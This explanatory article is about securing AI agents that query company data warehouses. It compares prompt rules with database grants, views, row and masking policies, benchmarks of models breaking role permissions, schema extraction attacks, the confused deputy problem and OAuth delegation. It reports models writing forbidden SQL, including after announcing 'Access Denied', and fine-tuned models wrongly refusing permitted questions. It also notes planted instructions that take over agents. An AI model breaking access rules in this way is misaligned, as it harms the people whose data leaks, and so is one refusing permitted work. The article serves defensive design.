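The password from 2020 sat unused, or at least unnoticed, for years. Attackers now find and use such credentials much faster. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November, deals with attackers who use AI agents to break into systems. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The weaknesses are familiar, but the tools search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. The agency warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

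An FBI alert on Artex, a tool that lets language models carry out most of an intrusion, says that some attacks went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). A one-hour credential could still be valid when an attacker finds it, because the three hours cover the work of getting in, and the attacker can use a credential found at the end of that work seconds later.

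Whether a stolen credential still works depends on the delay, d, between copying it and using it. Suppose a thief copies the credential at a random moment in its lifetime, L, and nobody revokes it. The chance that it still works is then 1 − d/L, or zero once d exceeds L.

| Delay before use | 15-minute lifetime | 1-hour lifetime | 90-day lifetime | No expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67% | 92% | over 99% | 100% |
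| 30 minutes | 0% | 50% | over 99% | 100% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 3.4 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A one-hour credential lifetime would therefore have made the old Snowflake passwords useless, along with nearly everything an infostealer collects for later sale. But an attacker who needs only five minutes to use a stolen credential would still succeed more than nine times in ten. Cutting the lifetime to 15 minutes helps somewhat, but an automated attacker could also shorten the delay between theft and use.

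Expiry is still useful after a fast theft because it ends the access even if nobody has noticed the break-in. The Drift thieves kept their access for at least ten days. A thief with a one-hour credential and no way to renew it would have to copy everything within the hour or break in again. The NCSC says current attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, so a second break-in would give defenders another chance to catch the thief. But the NCSC also warns that future tools may be stealthier.

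Renewing credentials also helps an attacker who keeps access to the server. Suppose malicious code runs unnoticed for a week on the server that hosts the retailer's agent and reads each new credential as it arrives. If every credential opens all 400 tables, the attacker needs only the first one. If each opens only the four tables its task needs, the attacker gets at most 200 tables from the week's 50 tasks, and probably far fewer, because many tasks will use the same tables. The attacker can't read payroll data unless one of the tasks needs it.

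## Permissions written in the prompt and permissions enforced by the database

Suppose the retailer decides that Ana may not see salaries. It can write this rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or it can set the rule in the database, which then checks every query, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

A prompt rule takes a minute to write, and it can cover things SQL can't express, such as not speculating about individual employees. But nothing forces the model to follow it, and attackers got past such rules in the job-listing experiment of 2023. Two later benchmarks tested an easier case, in which users simply ask for data their role doesn't cover. Even then, models broke the written rules too often for the prompt to be the only protection.

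### Four controls in the database

The simplest control is a grant on a whole table:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE returns TO ROLE merchandising;
```

Without such a grant on the payroll table, Ana can't query it directly, however she or the agent words the request. But she might need to know who works at which store, and the payroll table might be the only place that records it.

A *view* is a saved query that people can read as if it were a table. Administrators can create one that leaves out the salaries and give Ana access to that alone:

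```sql
CREATE SECURE VIEW store_staff AS
  SELECT employee_name, store_id FROM payroll;
GRANT SELECT ON VIEW store_staff TO ROLE merchandising;
```

Ana can query the view without permission for the payroll table itself. Databricks, for example, checks the view owner's access to the underlying table, but applies any row filters and masks according to the person running the query. The drawback is the number of views to maintain, which can reach 60 if analysts, store managers and auditors each need different columns from 20 tables.

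A *row access policy* attaches a condition to a table, and the database adds it as a filter to every query on that table. Suppose Ana may see returns only from the regions she covers, which a small table called `analyst_regions` lists. Adapting an example from Snowflake's *Use row access policies*, the retailer could write:

```sql
CREATE ROW ACCESS POLICY own_regions
  AS (row_region VARCHAR) RETURNS BOOLEAN ->
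  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM analyst_regions
          WHERE analyst = CURRENT_USER()
          AND region = row_region);
ALTER TABLE returns ADD ROW ACCESS POLICY own_regions ON (region);
```

For each row, Snowflake passes the region to the policy and returns the row only if the condition is true. It evaluates the condition with the policy owner's role, so Ana doesn't need access to `analyst_regions`. But the database must receive Ana's identity with the query, not just that of a shared service account. If many tables need the same rule, administrators can attach the policy to a tag, as Snowflake's *Tag-based row access policies* explains.

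The filter can mislead an agent because it produces no error. According to Snowflake's *Understanding row access policies*, a count on a protected table includes only the rows the user may see. If Ana asks how many items the whole company took back last month, the agent could report the northern figure as the company total. Row policies also don't stop anyone from inserting rows, or from changing or deleting rows they can see. To prevent that, the retailer has to withhold the privileges for those operations.

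A *masking policy* keeps the rows but replaces the values in a column. If Ana's role did include the payroll table, this policy would still hide the salaries:

```sql
CREATE MASKING POLICY hide_salary
  AS (val NUMBER) RETURNS NUMBER ->
  CASE WHEN CURRENT_ROLE() = 'PAYROLL_ADMIN' THEN val ELSE NULL END;
ALTER TABLE payroll MODIFY COLUMN salary SET MASKING POLICY hide_salary;
```

The condition can also test other things, including whether an agent is running the query. Snowflake's *Understanding Column-level Security* recommends masking instead of large collections of views, because administrators can write one policy and apply it to thousands of columns. The database applies the mask wherever the column appears in a query, including in filters and joins. If it masked only the displayed results, Ana could ask for the names of everyone who earns over 100,000 and learn something about their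 salaries without seeing the salary column.

Masks enforced by the database can produce wrong answers. If the agent looks up a customer by email address and that column is masked, the database compares the masked value with the real address and finds no match. The agent may then report that the customer doesn't exist. A masked value must have the same data type as its column, so a numeric salary can't be replaced with asterisks. If an administrator masks salaries with 0 instead of NULL, the agent will get an average salary of zero.

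### How often models follow a written policy

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds user roles to three existing sets of database questions. Spider covers many subjects with fairly small databases, BIRD uses larger real-world ones, and LiveSQLBench imitates work in a large company, including changes to the data. Together they contain 53 databases and 399 tables.

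A language model inferred from each database's *schema* (the tables, their columns and the links between them) what sort of organisation would use it, then proposed job roles with permissions for particular columns and operations. Software rejected a set of roles if two were nearly identical, or if the set would forbid almost everything or almost nothing. Four reviewers with database experience then judged each set, and at least three had to approve it. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed the first time and 16 passed after the model tried again. The reviewers revised the other nine. A program also randomly generated two or three administrator roles for each database, with broad but incomplete access.

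Another program then determined which questions each role could ask. It listed the columns and operations in each question's reference SQL, and if a role lacked permission for any of them, the correct response was to refuse. This produced 21,502 question-role pairs. The model under test received the schema, the role's permissions and the question, and had to write a query or refuse. Fei and colleagues counted a violation whenever the model wrote SQL for a forbidden question, or answered a permitted one using anything the role was not permitted to use.

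They tested 13 models. These are the violation rates for six of them, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, coder version | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

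About 65% of the BIRD pairs call for a refusal, so a model that ignored the policy would score about 65%. Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model trained to write SQL, did exactly that, and several other small models did much the same. The two DeepSeek versions differ far more than their skill at SQL would suggest, so reasoning before answering seems to help a great deal, but it isn't sufficient. In one case, Snowflake-R1-7B correctly worked out that marking audits as overdue required changing the table, which its role did not allow, but then wrote a read-only query instead of refusing.

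GPT-5's violation rate on BIRD rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the most difficult ones. Across all the models, the rate increased with the number of tables a query had to join.

Accuracy is harder to compare, because the score with roles covers only the permitted questions. On Spider, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 85.4% of all questions correctly without roles and 80.5% of the permitted ones with them. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 74.8% to 60.1%, partly because it refused many questions it should have answered. On BIRD, Sonnet's score rose from 53.7% to 64.7%, probably because the excluded forbidden questions tended to be harder.

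A violation also doesn't always leak data. Fei and colleagues broke down the violations of five models on BIRD. GPT-5-mini had about 194 in each run of 1,534 questions, but only 69 of those involved a forbidden column. In nearly all the others, the model used permitted columns to answer a question that needed different ones. At the retailer, for example, Ana might ask who earns the most and the agent might rank employees by hours worked. The database would run that query because it breaks no rule, and Ana would get a wrong answer.

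The retailer would probably see lower rates than these. Between half and three quarters of the benchmark's pairs are forbidden, far more than in an ordinary working week, and the strongest models in the study date from 2025. But even a lower rate would be too high if the prompt were the only thing protecting salaries.

### Training, examples and a second model

Fei and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they fine-tuned two open models on Spider questions with roles. Llama3-SQLCoder-8B's violations on Spider fell from 50% to 6%, but it wrongly refused 20% of all questions, up from none, and correctly answered only 45% of permitted questions, down from 61%. On BIRD, which it was not trained on, the share of permitted questions it answered correctly fell from 38% to 17%. The model seems to have learned to refuse more often without learning to apply the permissions.

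The second remedy added two, four or six worked examples to the prompt, half of them refusals. On LiveSQLBench, the examples helped Gemma 3 27B slightly, made DeepSeek's coder version worse and hardly affected GPT-5-mini.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested a different approach, in which a second model checks the first one's SQL. It gave each of 233 databases from Spider and BIRD four roles. One could read everything, one only some tables, one only some columns of every table, and one very little. As in the later study, a program determined the correct response from the permissions.

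They compared three designs. In the first, a single model read the policy and either wrote SQL or refused. In the second, one model wrote the SQL without seeing the policy, and GPT-4o-mini then compared the query with the policy. The third was a fine-tuned model. They scored each design's refusals with F1, which combines the share of forbidden questions it refused and the share of its refusals that were right. A perfect score is 1. Without examples in the prompt, the first two designs scored as follows:

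| Model writing the SQL | Spider, alone | Spider, with checker | BIRD, alone | BIRD, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

In one example, a user who could see employees' names but not their salaries asked for average salaries. The single model wrote the query, and the checker caught it. The checker also improved the SQL that reached users, raising GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on permitted Spider questions from 42% to 68%. Fine-tuned Mistral was even better at refusing on Spider, scoring 0.93, but it scored only 0.66 on BIRD.

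These models were small even by 2025 standards, and the benefit depended on which model did the checking. When Llama or Mistral did it, about half of the refusals were mistakes. Mistral sometimes began an answer with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query.

Long policies were a problem for every design. Klisura and colleagues wrote each policy as a list of grants and sorted the BIRD policies by length. The two-model design wrongly let through 5.5% of queries with short policies, which averaged 2,700 characters, and 33% with long ones, which averaged 22,700. The grant on the returns table shown earlier is 52 characters long, so one such line for each of the retailer's 400 tables would take about 21,000 characters. Listing only Ana's 60 tables would take about 3,100.

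The checker's success supports checking permissions in the database. Once the SQL exists, ordinary software can identify the columns it uses and compare them with the permissions, which is how both studies established the correct responses. A second model does the same job less reliably. Fei and colleagues also want the final check to stay in the database, and present their benchmark as a test of what happens before a query gets there.

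### Why the agent should still know its permissions

If the database enforces every rule, the retailer could leave permissions out of the prompt without making the protected data less safe, but the agent would be less useful. Fei and colleagues give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The agent joins the sales table to the employee table, which the analyst's role can't read, and the database rejects the query. The analyst gets no answer and may not learn that permissions were the reason.

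The error message may not help the agent recover. When a query names a table that the agent's role can't access, Snowflake reports that the object "does not exist or not authorized". The wording is deliberately ambiguous, as a post on Towards AI points out, so that outsiders can't use it to find out which tables exist. But the agent can't tell a misspelled name from a missing permission either. It may keep trying other names, and each attempt requires another call to the model.

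Weng, Liu and colleagues measured how much of this effort an agent can avoid with *BridgeScope*, a set of database tools for agents presented in January 2026. The tools look up the user's privileges and add a note above each table in the schema shown to the model, saying whether the user has access. The agent also gets a separate tool for each kind of operation that the user may perform on at least one table. If the user has read-only access, the agent gets a tool for SELECT queries but none for deleting. The software then checks every query before it reaches the database, in case the model ignores the notes or an injected instruction overrides them.

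The evaluation of BridgeScope used 300 tasks, half reading data and half changing it, with GPT-4o and Claude 4. It compared BridgeScope with a standard MCP server that had one tool for fetching the schema and one for running any SQL. When the user had the necessary permissions, the two systems needed about the same number of model calls and tokens. When the user didn't, BridgeScope needed 23% to 71% fewer calls and 30% to 82% fewer tokens before stopping. The largest reduction, from an average of 12,109 tokens to 2,194, came when a read-only user asked Claude to change data, because the model could detect immediately that it had no suitable tool.

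### What to show the model, and what can still leak

BridgeScope's notes reveal the names of tables that the user can't read. *Schema filtering* instead removes everything the user's role can't access before the schema reaches the model. This shortens the prompt and prevents the agent from planning a query around a restricted table, such as payroll.

Fei and colleagues tested schema filtering with five models on BIRD. Violations fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for four of them. The most dangerous violations, queries that would have correctly answered a forbidden question, fell much further. DeepSeek's coder version wrote 329 of these per run with the full schema and 54 with the filtered one.

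Filtering raised the violation rate of GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the five models, from 12.7% to 26.8%. With the full schema, the model could presumably identify that a question required a forbidden column and refuse. When filtering removed that column, the model tended to use the nearest substitute. The number of queries that answered a forbidden question from permitted columns rose from 126 to 266 per run, and few of them can have been correct. The database can't stop these queries, so a user would receive more wrong answers without warning.

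The retailer should therefore filter the list of tables in the prompt, enforce permissions in the database, and tell the agent that the list is incomplete. At the start of each task, its software could read the role's grants and describe in full only the tables and columns they cover. A single line could add that other data exists, including pay and personnel records, and that the agent should refuse questions about it. Neither study tested such a line, but it would give a model like GPT-5-mini a reason to refuse without revealing any table names. The query would then run under a role with the same grants. If an administrator withdrew a grant, the description would change with the next task.

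An agent may guess the names of columns that a filtered schema leaves out, such as `salary`, because people give columns predictable names. GPT-5-mini used real but forbidden columns in 144 queries per run when the schema left them out, more than twice as many as when the schema included them. The database refuses these queries, so the agent learns nothing from them unless the error message confirms that the column exists.

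Anything in the prompt can leak. *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities* (Klisura and Rios, 2024) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the database. The attacker sends a model random inputs, collects the SQL it writes and uses that to work out the table names, column names and data types. Against a filtered schema, the attack should mostly recover names the user was already allowed to see.

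Error messages have also leaked table names. According to Snowflake's *Secure objects*, querying a secure view whose underlying table had been deleted used to return an error with the table's full name, even to users who had access only to the view. Errors in row and masking policies also exposed the names of the tables those policies referenced. Snowflake now replaces such details with "Error in secure object" for most users.

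The error code stays the same, however. In one of Snowflake's examples, a protected function divides by zero. The message no longer mentions division, but it still includes code 100051, which anyone can look up. If the divisor comes from hidden data, the error reveals that the hidden value is zero. The retailer's own tool could replace every database error with one fixed sentence before it reaches the model, but then the agent would lose the messages it needs to correct ordinary mistakes in its SQL.

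## Shared service accounts and access as the user

The row policy on the returns table works only if the database can identify Ana as the user making the request. That depends on how the retailer's agent connects. The agent can use one service account for everybody, or it can connect in a way that makes the database apply Ana's own permissions. Engineers call the second arrangement *delegated access*.

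### Why companies share one account

To set up a shared account, an administrator only has to create it, grant it a role and store one credential. Oracle (2026) explains in a technical brief that many applications use shared accounts because companies already manage their employees in a central identity system, and giving each employee a database login as well would mean keeping two lists of users in sync.

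A shared account also saves time and computing power. Opening a database connection is slow, so applications keep a *connection pool*, a set of open connections that requests reuse. If every request uses the same account, it can take any free connection. The application can also store and reuse results, so if Ana and a colleague both ask for last month's total returns, the warehouse runs the query once. Reusing results is risky when users have different permissions, because Ana's colleague may not be allowed to see all the rows behind her total.

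Everyone who asks the same question through a shared account gets a figure based on the same rows. With row policies for each user, Ana's agent could report the northern total while the finance director's reports the company total, and they might not find out why the figures differ until they discuss them.

Some jobs also have no user. If the retailer's agent writes a stock report at three in the morning, nobody is signed in, so the agent can't run with a user's permissions. Databricks recommends using the application's own identity for background tasks, shared settings and usage logs.

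### What the shared account costs

A shared service account must be able to read every table that any of its users needs. Suppose nine departments use the agent to query a warehouse of 400 tables. Each department needs 20 tables that all of them use and 40 that no other department uses. The account then needs access to 20 + 9 × 40 = 380 tables, or 95% of the warehouse, although each department needs only 15%. The number also tends to grow, because somebody requests access when a new team joins, but nobody complains if the account keeps that access after the team stops using the agent.

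With a shared account, row policies stop distinguishing between users. The retailer's policy compares `CURRENT_USER()` with the names in `analyst_regions`, but the function returns the agent's name for every query. Users get no returns data if the agent isn't in the table, but they all get returns data for every region if an administrator adds the agent with all the regions.

The database log has the same problem. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) compares three ways for an agent's server to log in to a database. With a username and password, the log records the account. With a managed identity, which Microsoft's cloud provides so that nobody has to store a password, the log records the application. Only delegated access records the user's name. If salaries leaked from the retailer's payroll table, the log under either of the first two methods would show that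 the agent had read the table, but not who had asked it to.

The retailer could keep its own record of who asked what and match it to the database log by time, though this gets difficult when several people use the agent at once. Some databases let an application label its connection, for example with Ana's name, but Postgres doesn't verify this label or use it to decide permissions (Tianzhou, 2026, *On-Behalf-Of Database Access for AI Agents*).

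### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let each customer name a file for debugging output. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

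The compiler was a deputy, acting for whoever ran it. According to Hardy, the problem was that it ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the customer's, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Checking the file name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

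Like the compiler, the retailer's agent has permissions that its user lacks. Ana is allowed to read 60 tables and the agent's account can read 400, but the database checks only the account's permissions. That is why an employee could get everyone's salaries by asking the agent for them.

The agent's software could check Ana's permissions before it sends each query. To do that properly, it would need a copy of every grant, row policy and mask in the database, and it would have to work out what any SQL query might access. Each additional application would need its own copy. Oracle warns in its brief that policies spread across applications are hard to audit and update.

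With delegated access, the agent's own authority doesn't count, so Ana can't reach extra tables by going through the agent. But this doesn't solve the Trojan horse problem, which Hardy called the companion problem. Anyone who runs a program lends it their authority, whatever the program then does. If a customer plants a reply that takes over the agent, the agent uses Ana's permissions for the customer. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, count this as a confused deputy too, because the agent is authorised but nobody intended the use.

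### Exchanging Ana's token for one the warehouse accepts

The agent must prove to the warehouse that it is acting for Ana. Giving it her password would be simplest, but then it could do anything she can for as long as the password worked. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), now internet standard RFC 8693, describes a better method. It extends OAuth, the system that Drift's customers used to connect their accounts. A program sends a token to an *authorization server*, which issues a different one in return.

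At the retailer, the exchange would work like this:

1. Ana signs in to the chat assistant. The company's authorization server issues a token that names her and is valid only for the assistant.
2. The assistant sends that token back to the server as the *subject token*, which identifies the person it is acting for. It adds an *actor token*, which identifies the assistant, and names the warehouse as the place where it wants to use the result.
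3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. Ana's token can include a `may_act` claim, which names a program that may act for her.
4. The server issues a new token for the warehouse.
5. The assistant connects with the new token. The warehouse checks who issued it, whom it is meant for and whether it has expired, then applies Ana's permissions.

The new token contains a short list of *claims*, which the server signs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed:

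```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "warehouse",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "sql:read",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "chat-assistant" }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the issuer, `aud` the service that should accept the token, and `exp` the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The `scope` claim limits the kinds of action the assistant may take. The subject, `sub`, is Ana, and the actor, `act`, is the assistant.

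The actor token is optional. Without one, the new token names only Ana, and the warehouse can't distinguish the assistant from her. Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*, and reserve *delegation* for tokens that name both parties. Ana's permissions could be the same in either case, but only delegation makes it possible to distinguish the queries she typed from the agent's in a log. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a cruder form of impersonation, in which the agent skips the exchange and replays Ana's original token, and argues that this destroys the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

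The assistant should also prove its own identity to the server when it requests a token exchange. Otherwise, anyone who stole Ana's first token could exchange it for tokens to other systems.

The exchange doesn't link the two tokens afterwards. If Ana leaves the company and an administrator cancels her first token, the standard does not require the server to cancel the warehouse token. The agent could keep querying as her until the warehouse token expires, unless the retailer adds a way to pass on cancellations or the warehouse checks that her account is still active. The tokens in the standard's examples last between a minute and an hour.

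### Two agents in a chain

The chat assistant may pass the database work to a second agent that specialises in SQL. The second agent makes its own exchange, and the server puts one `act` claim inside another:

```json
{
  "aud": "warehouse",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sql-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "chat-assistant" }
  }
}
```

Ana is still the subject. The outer actor is the SQL agent, which is making the request, and the inner actor is the assistant that passed it the work. A longer chain has more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

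An investigator can read the whole history from this token, but the standard requires the warehouse to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information. If the retailer distrusted an assistant, a warehouse that followed the standard could not refuse a query on the grounds that the assistant had started the chain.

Permissions also don't have to narrow as the chain gets longer. Least privilege requires that the second agent get no more permissions than the first, but token exchange leaves this to the server's policy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a client may request and receive broader scopes than an earlier agent in the chain held. For example, the retailer's assistant might hold a token for read-only queries, and the SQL agent might then obtain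 one that also allows changes, if Ana is allowed to make changes and the server has no rule against it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that a token can't express which permissions must not be combined. A token that allows an agent to read documents and send email doesn't stop it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

Other kinds of token do enforce narrowing. Anyone who holds a *macaroon*, for example, can add restrictions before passing it on, but nobody can remove existing ones. Dantuluri and Sundi built a small credential broker on this idea. Each time one agent passes work to another, the broker issues a short-lived token that covers only that piece of work and is valid only for the receiving agent. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over the second agent, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could perform all 8,100 when the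 first agent passed on its own broad token, but an average of only 1.5 when the broker issued a new one.

Those two figures follow almost directly from the set-up, since the first token allowed everything and the second allowed only the task. The tests of the broker are more informative. It resisted 11 kinds of direct attack and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also pose as its agent, so the design depends on identifying agents reliably. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

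They also tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, all common tools for building agents, and found that none of the three limits what one agent passes to another unless a developer adds a limit. MCP does better because a token for one server will not work on another, but its authorization rules do not narrow permissions at each step or record a chain of agents.

### Databricks, Oracle and Azure SQL

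Each of the three companies has built a way for an agent to query data as its user. Oracle Database and Azure SQL are general-purpose databases, but many companies use them for analysis.

Databricks' *Authentication for agents* describes two authentication methods for agents that run on the Databricks Apps platform. The default is *app authorization*. Databricks creates a service account, which it calls a service principal, for each app, and all the app's users share that account's permissions. Apps can't share a service principal, and deleting an app also deletes its service principal.

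The alternative is *user authorization*, which is still in public preview, so an administrator has to switch it on. Databricks takes the user's credentials, restricts them to scopes the developer has chosen, and passes the app a token in a header of each request. The app uses the token to run the query, and the database applies the user's grants, row filters and masks. One of the scopes, `sql:restricted-query`, allows only read-only SQL. An app can use both methods, for example to write its usage log as itself and query the returns table as Ana. The user's token works only in the *workspace* where the app runs, a separate Databricks environment with its own settings. To reach data in another workspace, the retailer would have to move the app there or use a service principal instead.

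Oracle's Deep Data Security keeps the shared connections but runs each request with the user's permissions. According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, the application sends two tokens with each request, one identifying the user and the other authorising the application to use the database. The database checks both, then replaces the connection account's privileges with a *security context* that contains the user's identity and roles. When the application reuses the connection for somebody else, the database switches to that person's context. The connection account therefore needs little more than permission to connect and set up contexts. To open a session, an attacker would need a user's token, the application's token and the account's own credentials.

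Employees don't need their own database accounts either. Oracle's *Application Registrations, Users, and Roles* explains that administrators link roles in the company's identity system to roles in the database. If the retailer moves Ana to another department, her database permissions change when the application presents a new token for her.

Oracle supports two ways to obtain the application's token. The application can exchange Ana's token for one that names her as the subject, much as in the steps above, or it can request a token in its own name and send Ana's alongside it. In the second case, the database still takes Ana's roles from her token. Oracle calls this the most common pattern for AI agents and describes the result as the combined privileges of the user and the application, meaning the two sets are added together. Every user can therefore query, through the application, any table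 that an administrator grants to it. That is probably the intention for a product catalogue, but granting the application the payroll table would let every user query payroll, which recreates the confused deputy problem.

For narrower needs, trusted application code can switch on an extra role for one query. In Oracle's example, a marketing manager is allowed to see total sales of a product but not individual orders. The application activates a role that can read the orders, runs a fixed summary query and switches the role off. This is safe only if the agent can't write the query that runs while the role is active, so Oracle's brief recommends limiting such roles to trusted procedures.

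Microsoft announced its version for Azure SQL on 1 July 2026. The software is SQL MCP Server, which gives agents tools for reading and changing data. Ana signs in with Microsoft's identity service, the agent forwards her token, and the server exchanges it for one that Azure SQL accepts, then opens a connection as Ana. The administrator must leave any username or password out of the connection settings, because the server adds Ana's token when it connects.

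Each user gets a separate connection, so Azure SQL loses some of the efficiency of Oracle's design. The server will not start if delegated access and shared response caching are both turned on, which prevents one user from receiving another's stored results. The audit log records Ana as the user and records the application that connected on her behalf in a separate field, `obo_middle_tier_app_id`.

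| | Databricks | Oracle | Azure SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the database receives | Ana's token, limited to certain scopes | Ana's token and one for the application | A new token for Ana |
| Connections | The app opens one with Ana's token | Shared, with a context for each user | One or more for each user |
| Who appears in the audit log | Ana | Ana and the agent | Ana and the application |

These descriptions come from the vendors, so they explain how the designs should work, not how well they resist attack. Tianzhou argues that none of the four mainstream databases carries a user's identity the way agents need. Postgres and MySQL decide permissions from the account that connects. Older features of SQL Server and Oracle let one trusted program act as the user, but not a chain of programs. He does not discuss the newer designs from Oracle and Microsoft, though he wrote four weeks after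 Microsoft's announcement, and his company, Bytebase, sells software that sits in front of databases. His point about chains still seems right, because neither new design narrows permissions from one agent to the next.

### When the user's token goes missing

An agent that is supposed to act as a user can end up acting under its own identity without anybody noticing, because its answers still look normal. Databricks gives developers a helper function, `get_user_workspace_client()`, that connects using the user's token. Databricks warns that if the token is missing, the function falls back to the app's service principal without raising an error.

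For the retailer, this would expand access from 60 tables to everything the service principal can read. The error is hard to spot because nothing fails. Ana is unlikely to complain that the agent returned too much data, and a developer who tests with an administrator's account would see the same data with or without the error.

To test whether the user's token is getting through, Databricks recommends that the developer add a tool called `whoami`, which looks up the current user's name in Databricks, and then type "Who am I?" into the chat. The agent should reply with the developer's username. If it replies with a long string of letters and digits, that is the service principal's ID. A second person should then run the same test to confirm that each request gets its own identity. The developer can also run `SELECT current_user()` to check the SQL connection, and should remove the tool before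 real users arrive. Microsoft's sample application includes a similar check, a database view called `WhoAmI`.

The test shows only that the token got through on that day. A later change to the app's settings could break the connection between user and query again, so the retailer would do better to automate the check. Before each query, its software could compare the database's current user with the person signed in to the chat, and stop if they differ. This adds a small query each time, which the software can mostly avoid by checking once per session.

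*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports two similar failures on a production AI platform. In one, a gateway was supposed to restrict each user to a particular shared workspace. When it failed to link a user to the workspace, it fell back to a general login, and users could reach resources outside the workspace. In the other, the software reported that a user had entered a workspace even though the link had failed. No attacker was involved in either case, and the engineers fixed both by making the request fail when the link did. Two cases from one platform don't show how common the problem is, but both came from the ordinary practice of keeping a service running when one part breaks.

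### What delegated access leaves unsolved

**Jobs with no user.** The report that runs at three in the morning still needs an identity. Some systems can ask an absent user for approval through CIBA, a method described in *AI Identity*. The agent contacts the identity provider, which sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues a token if the user agrees. A prompt every night would annoy Ana. A refresh token would avoid the prompts, but it is the kind of long-lived credential that the Drift thieves stole. A scheduled job is usually better off with its own service account, because its queries hardly change from night to night and an administrator can list the tables it needs.

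**Consent.** Databricks asks users to approve an app once for each set of scopes. When Ana agrees to let the agent use SQL, she doesn't approve any particular query, and she may have forgotten agreeing by the time a planted instruction leads the agent to issue one. Asking her before every query would be no better, because she would soon stop reading the requests. The NIST post *Back to the Future* compares such repeated requests to attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually taps "approve".

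**Storing tokens.** An agent that acts for 200 people handles tokens for all of them. Databricks tells developers never to print tokens, log them or write them to files. Malicious code on the agent's server could still eventually collect tokens from all nine departments. Together, these would give access to the same 380 tables as the shared account, though each token would work only until it expired. NIST recommends tying a token to a secret key that the legitimate program holds, so that a copied token is useless by itself. This helps if the token leaks through a log, but helps less if the attacker controls the server that holds the key.

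**Delegated access gives the agent all of its user's access, needed or not.** The head of data may be able to read and delete all 400, so an agent acting for that person could do more damage than one with a shared read-only account. People seldom use most of their access, and excess permissions can go unnoticed for years. An agent that explores a database to find its way around is more likely to come across them. Scopes such as Databricks' read-only SQL block some kinds of operation, and Snowflake can limit an agent to part of its user's access.

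**Loss of user identity in agent chains.** Every program between Ana and the database has to pass her identity on. If the assistant asks a forecasting agent for help and that agent connects with its own service account, the database receives only that account's identity, even if every earlier step passed on Ana's. Some systems try to work out who is acting from the ID under which an application is registered with the authorization server. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that this method fails when several agents share one registration or when a request passes through other services.

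### Where the standards stand

Token exchange is an established standard, but it predates agents handing work to one another. Zhou and Zhang's November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), found that MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, standardise how programs identify themselves and request broad scopes. Research systems can tie permissions to much finer operations, but the protocols do not yet cover that.

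Several proposed internet standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) would fill parts of the gap. *Transaction Tokens* carry the details of a request through a company's internal services. The *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* lets a company's identity provider confirm a user's identity to another organisation's authorization server, but doesn't specify how the resulting token should describe an agent. The IETF's WIMSE working group deals with how programs prove their identity.

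McGuinness's draft would standardize how these tokens describe agents. It keeps the `sub` and `act` claims, adds a label for the type of actor (such as a person, a service or an AI agent), and recommends that sensitive systems check whether this actor may act for this user. McGuinness deliberately leaves out the rules for that decision, so each company would still have to write its own. The draft is one person's proposal, not an agreed standard. McGuinness published the first version in April 2026, and it expires on 1 November because such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed.

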